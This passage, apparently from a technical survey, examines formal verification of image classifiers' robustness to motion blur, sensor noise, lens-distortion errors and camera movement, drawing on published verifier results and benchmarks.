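The photo columns are for ResNet18, and the diagonal runs from top left to bottom right. Whenever the verifier did not prove robustness, it found a counterexample. No run timed out, which shows how much a single input helps. Limiting z to 0.4 made proofs far more common. With the largest kernel, 41 to 45 of the 50 photographs were proved robust, depending on the direction.

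The direction of blur clearly affects robustness on the digits. Part of the effect of diagonal blur comes from its length, since nine pixels along a diagonal cover 41% more distance than nine along a row. But the networks also withstood horizontal blur better than vertical blur, even though those kernels have equal length. For the photographs at size 9, the differences are too small to conclude much about direction.

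The smallest kernels are the most relevant to a robot like the one in the example. A person 4 metres from its camera fills 350 rows of the frame. If software crops the person and shrinks the crop to 32 rows, the 8.4-pixel smear from a 10-millisecond exposure becomes 0.8 pixels long. A 9-pixel streak on such a crop would correspond to a smear of almost 100 pixels in the original frame.

### Covering every kernel at once

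An older method aims to cover every blur kernel of a given size in a single proof, provided the kernel's weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, 2022) finds the darkest and brightest values in each pixel's neighbourhood and lets the pixel take any value in between. These limits are exact for each pixel taken alone, because some kernel reaches each of them.

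The proof rarely succeeds. For 3 by 3 kernels, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed certified 30% of images in the best case and none in the worst. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran the method on their own four sets of networks, it certified no images, and the verifier found counterexamples for nearly every image.

Because the pixels vary independently, most images in the set are not blurred versions of the original. In the example of a black door frame against a white wall, every pixel in the two columns on either side of one edge can take any value from black to white, which makes 1,440 free pixels. A real kernel would change all the pixels in a column alike, so a counterexample may be a speckled edge that no blur could produce.

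Mziou-Sallami and Adjed also report that fully connected networks became less robust as they gained neurons and layers, and conclude that complexity often reduces robustness. Their evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that the verification method produced this trend. Its bounds loosen with every layer, so it would certify fewer images for a deeper network even if that network were just as robust as a shallower one.

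### Why mixing differs from a longer exposure

The variable z in the parameterised kernel mixes a sharp image with a blurred one:

x' = (1 − z) · x + z · (P * x)

Here P is the full-length blur kernel. A longer exposure lengthens the streak, which increasing z does not do. If the full exposure leaves a streak of 9 pixels, an exposure five ninths as long leaves a streak of 5 pixels, each with a weight of 20%. Setting z to 5/9 instead gives the centre pixel a weight of 51% and the other eight 6% each, so a sharp copy of the scene remains under a faint blur. That would be correct only for a camera that paused in the middle of its movement.

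The two images can differ considerably, both visibly and in measurements. For soft-edged stripes that lie across the motion and repeat every 5 pixels, the real streak removes all contrast, while the mixture keeps 38%. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) uses a motion kernel with an explicit length L and notes that motion blur removes certain frequencies entirely. A mixture with z below about 0.8 never removes any frequency entirely.

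A certificate for all z from 0 to 1 therefore covers the sharp image and the 9-pixel streak, but none of the streaks in between. It could miss a failure like that of the invented detector, which occurs only at exposures between 6.1 and 6.2 milliseconds. Tests without proofs can easily avoid this problem by changing the length of the blur kernel. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, varies its horizontal kernel from 15 to 34 pixels.

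A verifier can do the same with a path made of short straight pieces. Let K_L be the streak of odd length L, with L equal weights. Between each length and the next, the analyst sets

K = (1 − z) · K_L + z · K_(L+2)

which has the required form, with A = K_(L+2) − K_L and B = K_L. Each piece needs its own run, and the certificate holds if all runs succeed.

The short mixtures turn out to be exact for a simple model of a streak. Suppose each pixel's weight is the share of the exposure that a moving point spends inside it. A centred streak of length ℓ, between L and L + 2, then has L weights of 1/ℓ and a smaller weight of (ℓ − L)/2ℓ at each end. The mixture gives the same kernel when

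z = (L + 2)(ℓ − L) / 2ℓ

A 5-millisecond exposure at a turning speed of 60 degrees a second produces a 4.2-pixel smear, for which L is 3 and z is 0.71. The three middle weights are 0.238 each and the two end weights are 0.143 each. Four runs, covering smears of 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9 pixels, are enough for every exposure up to 10.7 milliseconds at that speed. If the robot with the invented detector turned this fast, its failure would fall in the 5 to 7 pixel range, and a verifier would have to find it there or leave the case undecided.

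Brückner and Lomuscio convolve pixel values to which the camera has already applied its tone curve, whereas real blur averages light before that step. An analyst can instead convolve linear values and add the tone curve as another layer, provided the verifier can bound that curve. Brückner and Lomuscio also use the same kernel across the image, which is reasonable for a small crop but not for a whole frame during a turn.

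### Free kernels combined with pixel noise

A single streak direction is also a narrow assumption, and a moving camera adds noise as well as blur. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, present VeriDou, which handles both in one query. It gives each kernel weight its own variable, so a 5 by 5 kernel has up to 25, and adds a separate bounded error to each pixel. All of this still fits into one linear layer:

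x' = W · Z + x + R

Z holds the changes to the kernel weights, W holds shifted copies of the image, and R holds the pixel errors. The errors come after the blur, which is the physically correct order. This also keeps the layer linear, because blurring the errors would multiply the unknown kernel changes by the unknown pixel errors.

Duong and colleagues ran 14,340 queries on five sets of networks, with a limit of 30 seconds per query. The table shows their results with the verifier αβ-CROWN for a horizontal streak. The noise limit was 0.04, or about 10 of 255 levels.

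| Allowed disturbance | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with one fixed streak | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free kernel weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights, noise on half the pixels | 75 | 163 | 62 |
| Free weights, noise on all pixels | 50 | 206 | 44 |

These counterexamples are consistent with the earlier proofs. A network certified against one blur kernel is still safe against that kernel, and enlarging the set of disturbances can add failures but not remove them. The results show that a certificate for one kernel implies little about neighbouring kernels.

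It is less clear how many of the failures a camera could cause, because VeriDou's definition does not require the kernel weights to sum to 1. In the paper's example for streaks between 0 and 45 degrees, 11 weights range independently from 0 to 1/5. Taken literally, this allows any sum from 0, which gives a black image, to 2.2, which more than doubles the brightness. Setting the centre weight to 1 minus the sum of the others would remove these cases and keep the layer linear, but the ranges must then be narrow enough to keep the centre weight from becoming negative.

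This also weakens Duong and colleagues' inference that failures occur at intermediate blur angles. They base it on streaks between 0 and 30 degrees, where the older approach, which mixes fixed kernels at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, proved 189 of 270 cases, compared with 98 for free weights. But free weights also allow lopsided shapes and changes in brightness, which could explain the difference, so someone would have to test real streaks at, say, 20 degrees to confirm the failures.

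The extra freedom also makes proofs slower. In a test with arbitrary kernels, verification timed out in 87 of 300 cases when 20% of the weights were free, and in 168 when all of them were free.

### Training a network for easier proofs

The networks in Oval21, one of VeriDou's five benchmarks, were much more robust than those in the other four. Duong and colleagues found counterexamples in 24% of cases for Oval21 and in 65 to 99% for the others, counting only counterexamples that a visual similarity measure rated as close to the original. They attribute the difference to robust training.

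Certified training is the form of robust training most closely tied to verification. It lowers an upper bound on the loss over the whole allowed set, rather than the loss at the worst setting that a search finds. The bound is usually computed by passing intervals through the network at every training step. The network learns weights that keep these intervals narrow, which makes later proofs easier.

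*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that training with tighter linear bounds consistently gives worse results than training with looser interval bounds. The best current methods combine interval bounds with a search for worst-case inputs, because interval bounds alone restrict the network too much and lower its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Training also tends to start with small perturbations and gradually increase them. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the allowed change per pixel grows from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

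*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) applies certified training to disturbances such as the motion blur from a shaking camera. The one-input blur layer in principle suits this training if the trainer splits the range of z. Without splitting, the intervals would let every pixel vary independently and bring back the looseness of the all-kernels method. In the 3 by 3 example, the pixel of value 0.9 − 0.5z varies by 0.5 over the full range of z, but by only 0.05 over a tenth of that range.

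### A manufacturer's blur function in a wildfire detector

Real blur functions are often too complicated for a linear layer to represent. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *veriFIRE* with an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. One network picks out suspicious spots in infrared images. A second network takes a 25 by 25 crop from the current frame and the matching crop from an earlier frame, and gives a score for fire. The project verified this second network, which has 92,481 parameters.

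A new fire seen from far away is smaller than a pixel, so its shape in the image depends almost entirely on the sensor's blur. That blur differs slightly between units of the same model. The manufacturer supplied a function that takes the fire's position within a pixel and a blur parameter σ, and returns how the fire's energy spreads over 5 by 5 pixels. The function is nonlinear and comes from a simulation, so verifiers can't process it directly.

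Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it. The network takes four inputs: the horizontal and vertical position, σ and the fire's intensity. A fixed layer adds the small network's 25 output values to a recorded background and passes the result to the scoring network. The verifier treats the whole chain as one network and tries to prove that the fire score stays above the alarm threshold for every allowed combination of the four inputs.

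With αβ-CROWN and a limit of four hours per background, the results were:

| Outcome | Cases | Share | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 27% | 2.2 hours |
| Counterexample | 212 | 11% | 44 seconds |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 62% | 4-hour limit |

Proofs took longer to find than counterexamples, which came quickly, so a longer time limit would probably add more proofs than counterexamples. The paper gives two different numbers of queries. The set-up lists 1,698 backgrounds, but the results list 2,011, which is the sum of the three outcomes. The paper also reports an average time of 2,188 seconds over all queries, which is correct only if timeouts count as zero. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 3.1 hours.

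A simpler property of the same network was much easier to check. Refaeli and colleagues tested whether making the fire up to twice as intense could ever lower the network's score below its starting value. This query has one input, and the verifier resolved each of the 2,011 cases within five minutes, producing 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples. The counterexamples aren't necessarily missed fires, because a slight drop in a high score also violates the property.

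Nobody has verified the imitation itself, and Refaeli and colleagues leave that to future work. Its errors on the training and validation samples were below the sensor's noise, but its error could be larger on inputs between those samples. An engineer can easily check a counterexample by putting the same four inputs into the manufacturer's function, but can't check a proof this way. If somebody established a maximum error for the imitation, the verifier could add that margin to each of the 25 output values, which would require 25 more inputs.

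### Putting a limit on random noise

Exposure and speed limit the amount of blur, but Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no useful certificate can cover every value it might take. An analyst can instead choose a box that contains nearly all noise patterns and try to prove robustness within it.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. To keep all of them inside the box with 99% probability, the chance of each one leaving it must be at most about 0.01 / 150,528, or 7 in 100 million. For Gaussian noise, this sets the limit at 5.4 standard deviations. The limit is safe even when the errors are correlated, as they are after demosaicing, because it comes from adding up the individual probabilities. It grows slowly with the number of values, reaching 5.9 standard deviations for a full colour frame from the example camera and 7.2 for an hour of 224 by 224 video at 30 frames a second.

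In good light, the example camera's noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 levels, so the box extends 6 to 9 levels each way, close to the 8 levels common in research. In its brightened dark frames, where the standard deviation is 13 to 26 levels, the box extends 70 to 140 levels. 140 levels is more than half the range from black to white, which is too wide for useful certificates, as the earlier grey-frame example showed. Verifiers accept a separate limit for each pixel, so the analyst should at least base each limit on the pixel's brightness.

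The Gaussian formula is also least reliable far from the mean. At a mean of 10 electrons, shot noise is more than 5.4 standard deviations above the mean about 70 times as often as Gaussian noise would be. If all 150,528 values in a frame were that dark, about three in ten frames would fall outside the box. Limits for dark scenes should therefore come from the Poisson distribution or from measured dark frames, with a separate list of hot pixels.

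Even a box of the right size is very pessimistic, because it includes cases where all the errors push the network's score in the same direction. Suppose the score depends on the average of all 150,528 values. Independent noise with standard deviation σ typically moves this average by σ/388, since the errors mostly cancel. The box includes the case where every value rises by 5.4σ, which moves the average about 2,100 times as far. The proof can therefore fail for a network that handles real noise without trouble.

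### Probabilistic certificates for noise

Randomised smoothing takes a different approach. The program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to select a label and 10,000 to estimate how often it wins. If p is a lower confidence limit on the winning share, no disturbance with a Euclidean length below

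R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winning label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The paper sets the noise to σ = 0.25 on a scale from black (0) to white (1), and allows a 0.1% chance that the limit p is wrong. If all 10,000 copies agree, R is 0.80.

This is a poor match for sensor noise, because the certificate covers the worst disturbance of a given length, and even harmless noise has a large length in an image with many pixels. With a standard deviation of 1.4 levels, the noise on a 224 by 224 image has a length of about 2.1, well beyond 0.80. The certificate also applies to the majority vote, not the original network, as Liu, Chi and colleagues stress.

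Their own method leaves the network unchanged and makes a statement about probability: with confidence 1 − β, the detector still finds the object in at least a share 1 − α of disturbed images. It samples disturbed images, estimates a range for the network's raw outputs, and then checks the final step of the detector, which removes duplicate boxes, for every output in that range. Estimating the range takes at least

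2 ln(1/β)/α + 2 + 2 ln(2/α)/α

samples. For α = 1% and β = 0.1%, that is 2,444. For a plain yes-or-no question, direct sampling is cheaper, since 688 noisy images without a single miss support the same statement.

| Method | What it covers | Network it applies to | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over a box of 5.4σ | Every pattern in the box | Original | A proof with 150,528 inputs |
| Randomised smoothing | Every disturbance shorter than R | Majority vote | 10,100 runs |
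| Direct sampling | At least 99% of noise patterns | Original | 688 runs without a failure |

Direct sampling is enough for noise alone. For noise together with blur, an analyst can combine it with a verifier. Once a noise pattern n is drawn, it is just a fixed image, and adding it after the blur changes only the bias of the blur layer:

x' = (I * A) · z + I * B + n

The query still has one input. Checking 688 noise patterns on each of the four pieces of the path up to 9 pixels takes 2,752 runs. If every run ends in a proof, the analyst can be 99.9% confident that, for at least 99% of noise patterns, the model doesn't fail on that image at any streak length up to 9 pixels. A timeout has to count as a failure. Strictly, the noise should also change with z, because blur alters each pixel's brightness, but in good light the example camera's noise varies so little with brightness that this hardly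 matters.

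## Proving robustness to lens distortion and camera movement

The blur layer in the last section works because each pixel's value changes linearly with blur strength. A warp moves image points instead of mixing them. When a camera mount slips or a lens coefficient is wrong, each pixel takes its value from a different place, and a tiny change in the warp parameter can change that value from white to black and back.

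### Why warps are harder than blur

Suppose the example camera turns to the right by an angle ψ (yaw). A pixel that lies X pixels to the right of the centre and Y pixels below it now shows what the original image had at

X₀ = f · tan(α + ψ), with α = arctan(X / f)

Y₀ = f · Y / (f cos ψ − X sin ψ)

This position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, with closer pixels weighted more heavily (bilinear interpolation). The position changes smoothly as ψ grows, but the resulting pixel value has a kink wherever the position crosses from one group of four pixels into the next.

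For example, a white pixel near the centre may have a black pole covering the third and fourth pixels to its right. As the camera turns by 0.6 degrees, the position from which the pixel's value is sampled moves 8.4 pixels to the right. The value stays at 1 (white) for the first two pixels, drops to 0 (black) over the third, stays there for the fourth, then climbs back to 1 and remains there. A verifier needs upper and lower bounds that are linear in the camera angle ψ. The lowest line above this curve is constant at 1, and no line below it averages much more than 0. These bounds therefore give almost no information about the pixel's value, although it has exactly one value at each angle.

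### Sample, fit and shift

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side of the curve. At each angle, the lower limit is the highest of the lower lines, and the upper limit is the lowest of the upper lines. For the pole, two lower lines form a V that follows the dip and removes 44% of the area between the old limits. The upper limit stays at 1 because lines combined in this way can't follow a dip from above.

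For each pixel, their method finds the lower limit in four steps:

1. Draw random parameter values from the range and compute the pixel's value at each.
2. Divide the range into as many parts as there are lines. For each part, find the line that lies closest to the samples there without rising above any sample in the whole range.
3. Calculate how far the true curve could dip below the lines between samples.
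4. Lower the lines by that amount.

The upper limit works the same way in reverse. The third step turns a good guess into a proof using a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a value can change. Near the centre of the example camera's frame, the position moves 14 pixels per degree. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the curve changes by at most 14 per degree. The fitted line is no steeper than that, so the gap between line and curve changes by at most 28 per degree. If a program divides the 0.6-degree range into 1,000 slices and measures the gap in the middle of each, no angle is more than 0.0003 degrees from a measurement. The worst gap is therefore at most 0.0084 worse than the worst measured one, or about two of 255 levels. To save computation, Batten and colleagues split only the slices where a large violation is still possible, and they stop once the uncertainty is below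 0.01.

The tests used 50 handwritten digits, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. On a small convolutional network, two lines per side certified 48% of the images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, compared with 20% for single lines. For small image shifts, the share certified rose from zero to 32%. Using two lines helped little on a two-layer network because it was tested only on small movements, for which the curves are nearly straight.

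In one test, on CIFAR-10 photographs with a combined rotation and shear, nearly all of the improvement over an older method called DeepG came from the new verifier rather than from better limits. DeepG certified 54.2%, single lines with the new verifier certified 65.0%, and two lines per side certified 66.0%.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) presents Super-DeepG, a much faster version of DeepG. DeepG fits single lines with a general-purpose solver, one pixel at a time. The best line always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG uses a formula to find the best line through each sample, then keeps the best of these. It also replaces the step-by-step search for violations with equal slices, so a graphics processor can handle all pixels at once. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40, a factor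 of 526, and the certified share stayed at 98%. Part of this speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. In the other tests the certified share was equal or higher, with the largest gain from 69 to 75% for scaled photographs.

The speed matters because it makes splitting the range affordable. Batten and colleagues argue against splitting, since every piece needs its own verifier run. The results for the rotated digits suggest otherwise:

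| Method | Width of each piece | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batten and colleagues, two lines per side | 6 degrees | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG, one line per side | 6 degrees | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG, one line per side | 1 degree | 98% | 0.40 s |

Using two lines works better than using one on wide pieces, but using one line on narrow pieces works better still. The network classified only 98 of the 100 unrotated digits correctly, so the 98 certified in the last row are the most possible. The times are only roughly comparable, because Cohen and colleagues could not run the older method and used its published results.

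On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees either way, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The network had no special training for rotations. A rival method ran out of memory on the finest split. Like the method of Batten and colleagues, Super-DeepG covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. None of these transformations can reproduce the change in perspective when a camera turns sideways.

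### From camera pose to pixel bounds

Durand and colleagues extended the piecewise-linear method to perspective. They start from a movement of the camera, which has three angles and three distances. For a flat surface with normal n at distance d, a rotation R and a translation t give the homography

H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹

This is the formula used to simulate motion blur, and the minus sign comes only from describing the plane differently. To find a pixel's value in the new view, the program multiplies its position by H⁻¹, divides by the third coordinate and interpolates in the original image. It then samples, fits and shifts as before, with two lines per side, and passes the limits to a verifier.

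The division is the new difficulty, because it fails when the third coordinate is zero. For yaw, this happens when a pixel's viewing ray is at right angles to the original optical axis. A pixel at the right edge of the example camera's frame reaches that angle after a turn of 51 degrees, far outside any range worth certifying. Within a small range, the pixel's position changes fastest at one end, so computing the Lipschitz constant takes only a few evaluations.

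Durand and colleagues also improved the older code. Among other changes, they added parameter values that it had missed when searching for the steepest slope. Omitting values can make the Lipschitz constant too small, in which case the limits don't hold everywhere and a certificate based on them proves nothing. They checked their own constants against finely sampled curves, a sensible test for any code of this kind. For 5-degree rotations, computing the limits took 7 seconds per digit instead of 88, and 99 seconds per photograph instead of 910. For 20-degree rotations, the limits were up to 7% tighter.

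The flat-scene assumption is needed only when the camera changes position. If the camera only rotates, t is zero, the plane drops out of the formula, and the homography holds for any scene. But if the camera moves sideways, treating the scene as a flat wall makes a person in front of the wall shift too little, as in the simulation of motion blur, so the certificate doesn't cover the image the camera would record. The method therefore suits road markings, signs and runways much better than corridors with people in them.

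The table gives the percentage of images certified, out of 100 for each dataset.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, 0 to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, 0 to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards, 0 to 1 metre | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 metre | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 metre | 53 | 24 | 0 |

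On the photographs, the results for roll and sideways movement were the best by a wide margin. In this set-up, roll and sideways movement are exactly a rotation and a shear of the picture, and Durand and colleagues point out that training often includes such changes. The units are less meaningful than they seem, because digits and web photographs come without a known camera, so the researchers had to choose a focal length, and because a movement in metres depends on an assumed height above the ground.

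A network may still classify an image correctly when the image has no certificate, because the limits, like an ε-ball, also include images that no camera movement produces. Durand and colleagues read the results as evidence of systematic weaknesses in the networks, but loose limits probably explain part of them. For yaw on the digits, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree to 57% at 3 degrees, 25% at 5 and zero at 10. Durand and colleagues name splitting the range as the usual remedy for large movements. Super-DeepG's results suggest that splitting would help, since Super-DeepG certified 98% of digits over a much wider range of rotation than the 5 degrees of roll in the table, where the share was 61%. The networks differ, so splitting alone can't be assumed to explain the gap.

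The same caution applies to the zeros for traffic signs, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 of those queries. If the researchers tried each of the six movements on all 100 images, about 30% of the queries are undecided. The table therefore doesn't show that every sign fails, although the networks are probably fragile, since they had also done badly in earlier tests with pixel-wise bounds.

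Turning the camera also leaves an empty strip at the edge of the simulated image, which the main tests filled with black. Filling it with a reflection of the image instead raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 images from 34% to 42% for 2.5 degrees of yaw. At 5 degrees the share rose only from 7% to 9%, and the traffic-sign results didn't change. A real camera would record more of the scene in that strip, which neither method reproduces.

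Durand and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicts whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They certified 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The 16% is surprisingly low, because if the example camera looked ahead from 100 metres above level ground, a 10-centimetre movement would shift no point on the ground by more than 0.4 pixels. Some of the remaining 84% may therefore be failures of the proof rather than the classifier. Theau and Ducoffe's tests of a landing system used roll ranges of at least 2 degrees either way, so even a certificate for 1 degree would not cover them.

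Computing the limits is also slow, taking 31 minutes for an average photograph, compared with 41 seconds for the verifier. Super-DeepG's formulas for fitting lines don't depend on the type of warp, so they could probably speed this up.

### Smoothing over camera poses

Randomised smoothing suits camera angles better than sensor noise because each random draw is a single number instead of one for every pixel. Suppose a program turns the view by a random angle with standard deviation σ for each vote. If the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, the camera can turn by up to σ · Φ⁻¹(p), the formula from the last section, without changing the result. With σ at 1 degree and p at 99%, this limit is 2.3 degrees.

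Getting the other views is difficult because a robot has only one image at any moment. If the camera only rotates, the program can warp that image. But the warped image lacks content at its edges, and warping an image twice gives slightly different pixels from warping it once, so a strict proof has to allow for interpolation error. If the camera changes position, warping can't supply background that was hidden behind nearby objects, so the program needs a 3D model of the scene.

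Hu and colleagues published certificates based on smoothing over camera motion in 2022 and a pixel-wise version in 2024. Durand and colleagues note that this work requires a point cloud of the scene, which is reasonable to expect for a robot in a mapped warehouse but hard to get for a car on an unfamiliar road. As with sensor noise, the certificate is only probabilistic and applies to the vote over many views, so the robot has to use that vote in operation. With 100 views per frame at 30 frames a second, the network would have to run 3,000 times a second.

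### How far the competition benchmark reaches

Hu and colleagues also built MetaRoom, an indoor dataset with dense point clouds, which supplies the camera-movement benchmark in the yearly competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The task is to prove that a network keeps its label for an object, out of 20 classes, while the camera turns about one axis or moves along another. The benchmark gives the verifiers the lowest and highest value each pixel takes when the point cloud is projected from many camera positions. The images measure 56 by 32 pixels, so a movement with one parameter becomes a box with 5,376 independent inputs.

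The movements in the benchmark are tiny, for example 0.00025 degrees or 10 micrometres either way. On the example camera, 0.00025 degrees shifts the image by 0.0035 pixels. A robot turning at 60 degrees a second rotates 0.6 degrees during a 10-millisecond exposure. Covering that range in pieces of the benchmark's size, 0.0005 degrees each, would take 1,200 verifier runs. The competition allows about three and a half minutes per query, so a single image could take up to 70 hours.

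The point cloud may be one reason the ranges are so small. Interpolated pixels change gradually, but when a program projects separate points, a pixel can switch abruptly between points as the camera moves. Treating the pixels as independent also makes robustness over wide ranges practically impossible to prove, for the same reason as with the ε-ball. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), gives the same example ranges, so the task didn't become more realistic between the two editions.

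Verifiers are improving quickly. In 2026 the winner, αβ-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. These totals cover 24 benchmarks, including sentence classification and power grids, so they are weak evidence of progress on camera movement.

The competition also shows that a verifier's answer can be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result for αβ-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Most proofs, unlike counterexamples, come with nothing a user can check. The organisers aim to require checkable proofs in the long term. Until then, running a second, independently written verifier is a simple precaution for any important certificate.

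### A bound for distortion coefficients

The homography method assumes that the lens distortion is known and already corrected. The limit derived below for errors in the distortion coefficients comes from the distortion formula, not from experiments.

To fill a pixel of the corrected frame, the software reads the recorded frame at a position that depends on the coefficients. For a pixel with ideal coordinates x and y, at radius r, the horizontal position is

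c_x + f · x · (1 + k1 r² + k2 r⁴ + k3 r⁶)

where c_x is the principal point, and the vertical position has the same form. The values x, y and r belong to the output pixel, so they stay fixed when the coefficients change. The position is therefore affine in the coefficients, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each one. There is no tangent and no division, which makes this warp simpler than a turn of the camera.

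An error δ1 in k1 moves the position towards or away from the centre by f · r³ · δ1, and an error δ2 in k2 moves it by f · r⁵ · δ2. If the recorded frame changes by at most G levels per pixel of distance, then

|change in the pixel's value| ≤ G · f · | r³ δ1 + r⁵ δ2 |

The recorded frame is the same throughout, and the true coefficients lie somewhere in the range. A certificate over the range therefore guarantees that the network gives the same label as it would with a perfect correction. The analyst needs neither D⁻¹ nor an undistorted photograph.

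The table applies the bound to an error of 0.01 in k1 on the example camera. A slope of 255 levels per pixel is a perfectly sharp edge between black and white, and a slope of 10 is gentle shading.

| Distance from centre (pixels) | Shift of the position read (pixels) | Bound for G = 255 (levels) | Bound for G = 10 (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.06 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 255 | 10 |
| 640 | 4.1 | 255 (full range) | 41 |
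| 734 (corner) | 6.2 | 255 (full range) | 62 |

If the frame contains one perfectly sharp edge, the bound is useless more than 400 pixels from the centre, which is nearly half of the frame. Real lenses soften edges. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0.75 pixels lowers the steepest slope to about 136 levels per pixel, which moves the limit out to 494 pixels but still leaves the outer part of the frame without a useful bound.

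Most of this looseness comes from using one slope for the whole image. On a plain wall in the corner, where neighbouring pixels differ by 2 levels, a shift of 6.2 pixels changes the value by at most 12. The program should therefore use the steepest slope along the short path that each position travels. It can also find the exact limits, because radial coefficients move the position along a straight line through the centre, and between four neighbouring pixels the interpolated value is a quadratic function of k1. The highest and lowest values must lie at the ends of the path, where it crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, or at a turning point of one of these quadratics.

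Exact limits for each pixel still treat the pixels as independent, although a single k1 moves them all together, and the method that covers every blur kernel at once does the same. Sampling, fitting and shifting with k1 as the parameter is better because it preserves the dependence between pixels. In the corner, the Lipschitz constant for a sharp edge is 1 · 800 · 0.918³, or about 619 per unit of k1. For k1 within 0.01 of its calibrated value, about 1,240 slices keep the safety margin below 0.01. This requires only modest computation, since Cohen and colleagues tested up to 25,000 slices per piece.

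The number of pieces a proof would need depends mostly on the size of the network's input. Suppose a classifier looks at a person near the right edge of the frame, in a crop shrunk from 350 rows to 32. Moving k1 across its whole range shifts the corrected picture there by about 20 pixels, or just under 2 pixels in the shrunken crop. Super-DeepG's one-degree pieces move the corner of a 32-pixel photograph by 0.4 pixels, and it used them to certify 65 of the 74 photographs that the network classified correctly. At the same step size, five pieces would cover the whole range of k1. Shrinking the crop by averaging adds no difficulty, because an average of straight-line limits is also a straight-line limit.

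The size of the network is likely to be the main obstacle to proving robustness for a detector that reads the full frame. The example camera's frame has about 290 times as many pixels as the 56 by 56 images that the TinyImageNet network takes, while lens distortion adds only a few inputs to the query.

With two coefficients, the errors in k1 and k2 are strongly correlated, so the verifier should take z as its input instead of k1 and k2. The coefficients are then θ̂ + Lz, where θ̂ is their estimate and LLᵀ = Σ is its covariance, and the position is still affine in z. In the earlier invented calibration, where the correlation is −0.95, limiting each entry of z to ±2.45 covers the whole 95% ellipse and moves the corner by at most 10 pixels. The maximum movement is about 7 pixels over the ellipse itself and 19 pixels with separate limits on k1 and k2.

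The same argument works for other coefficients. An error in p1 or p2 moves the position by at most 3 · f · r² times the error. OpenCV's fisheye model is also affine in its coefficients, with the cube of the ray's angle in place of r³. But the focal length multiplies the distortion terms, so if the focal length and a distortion coefficient are both uncertain, the position contains the product of two unknowns, and the Lipschitz constants have to hold for every combination in the range.
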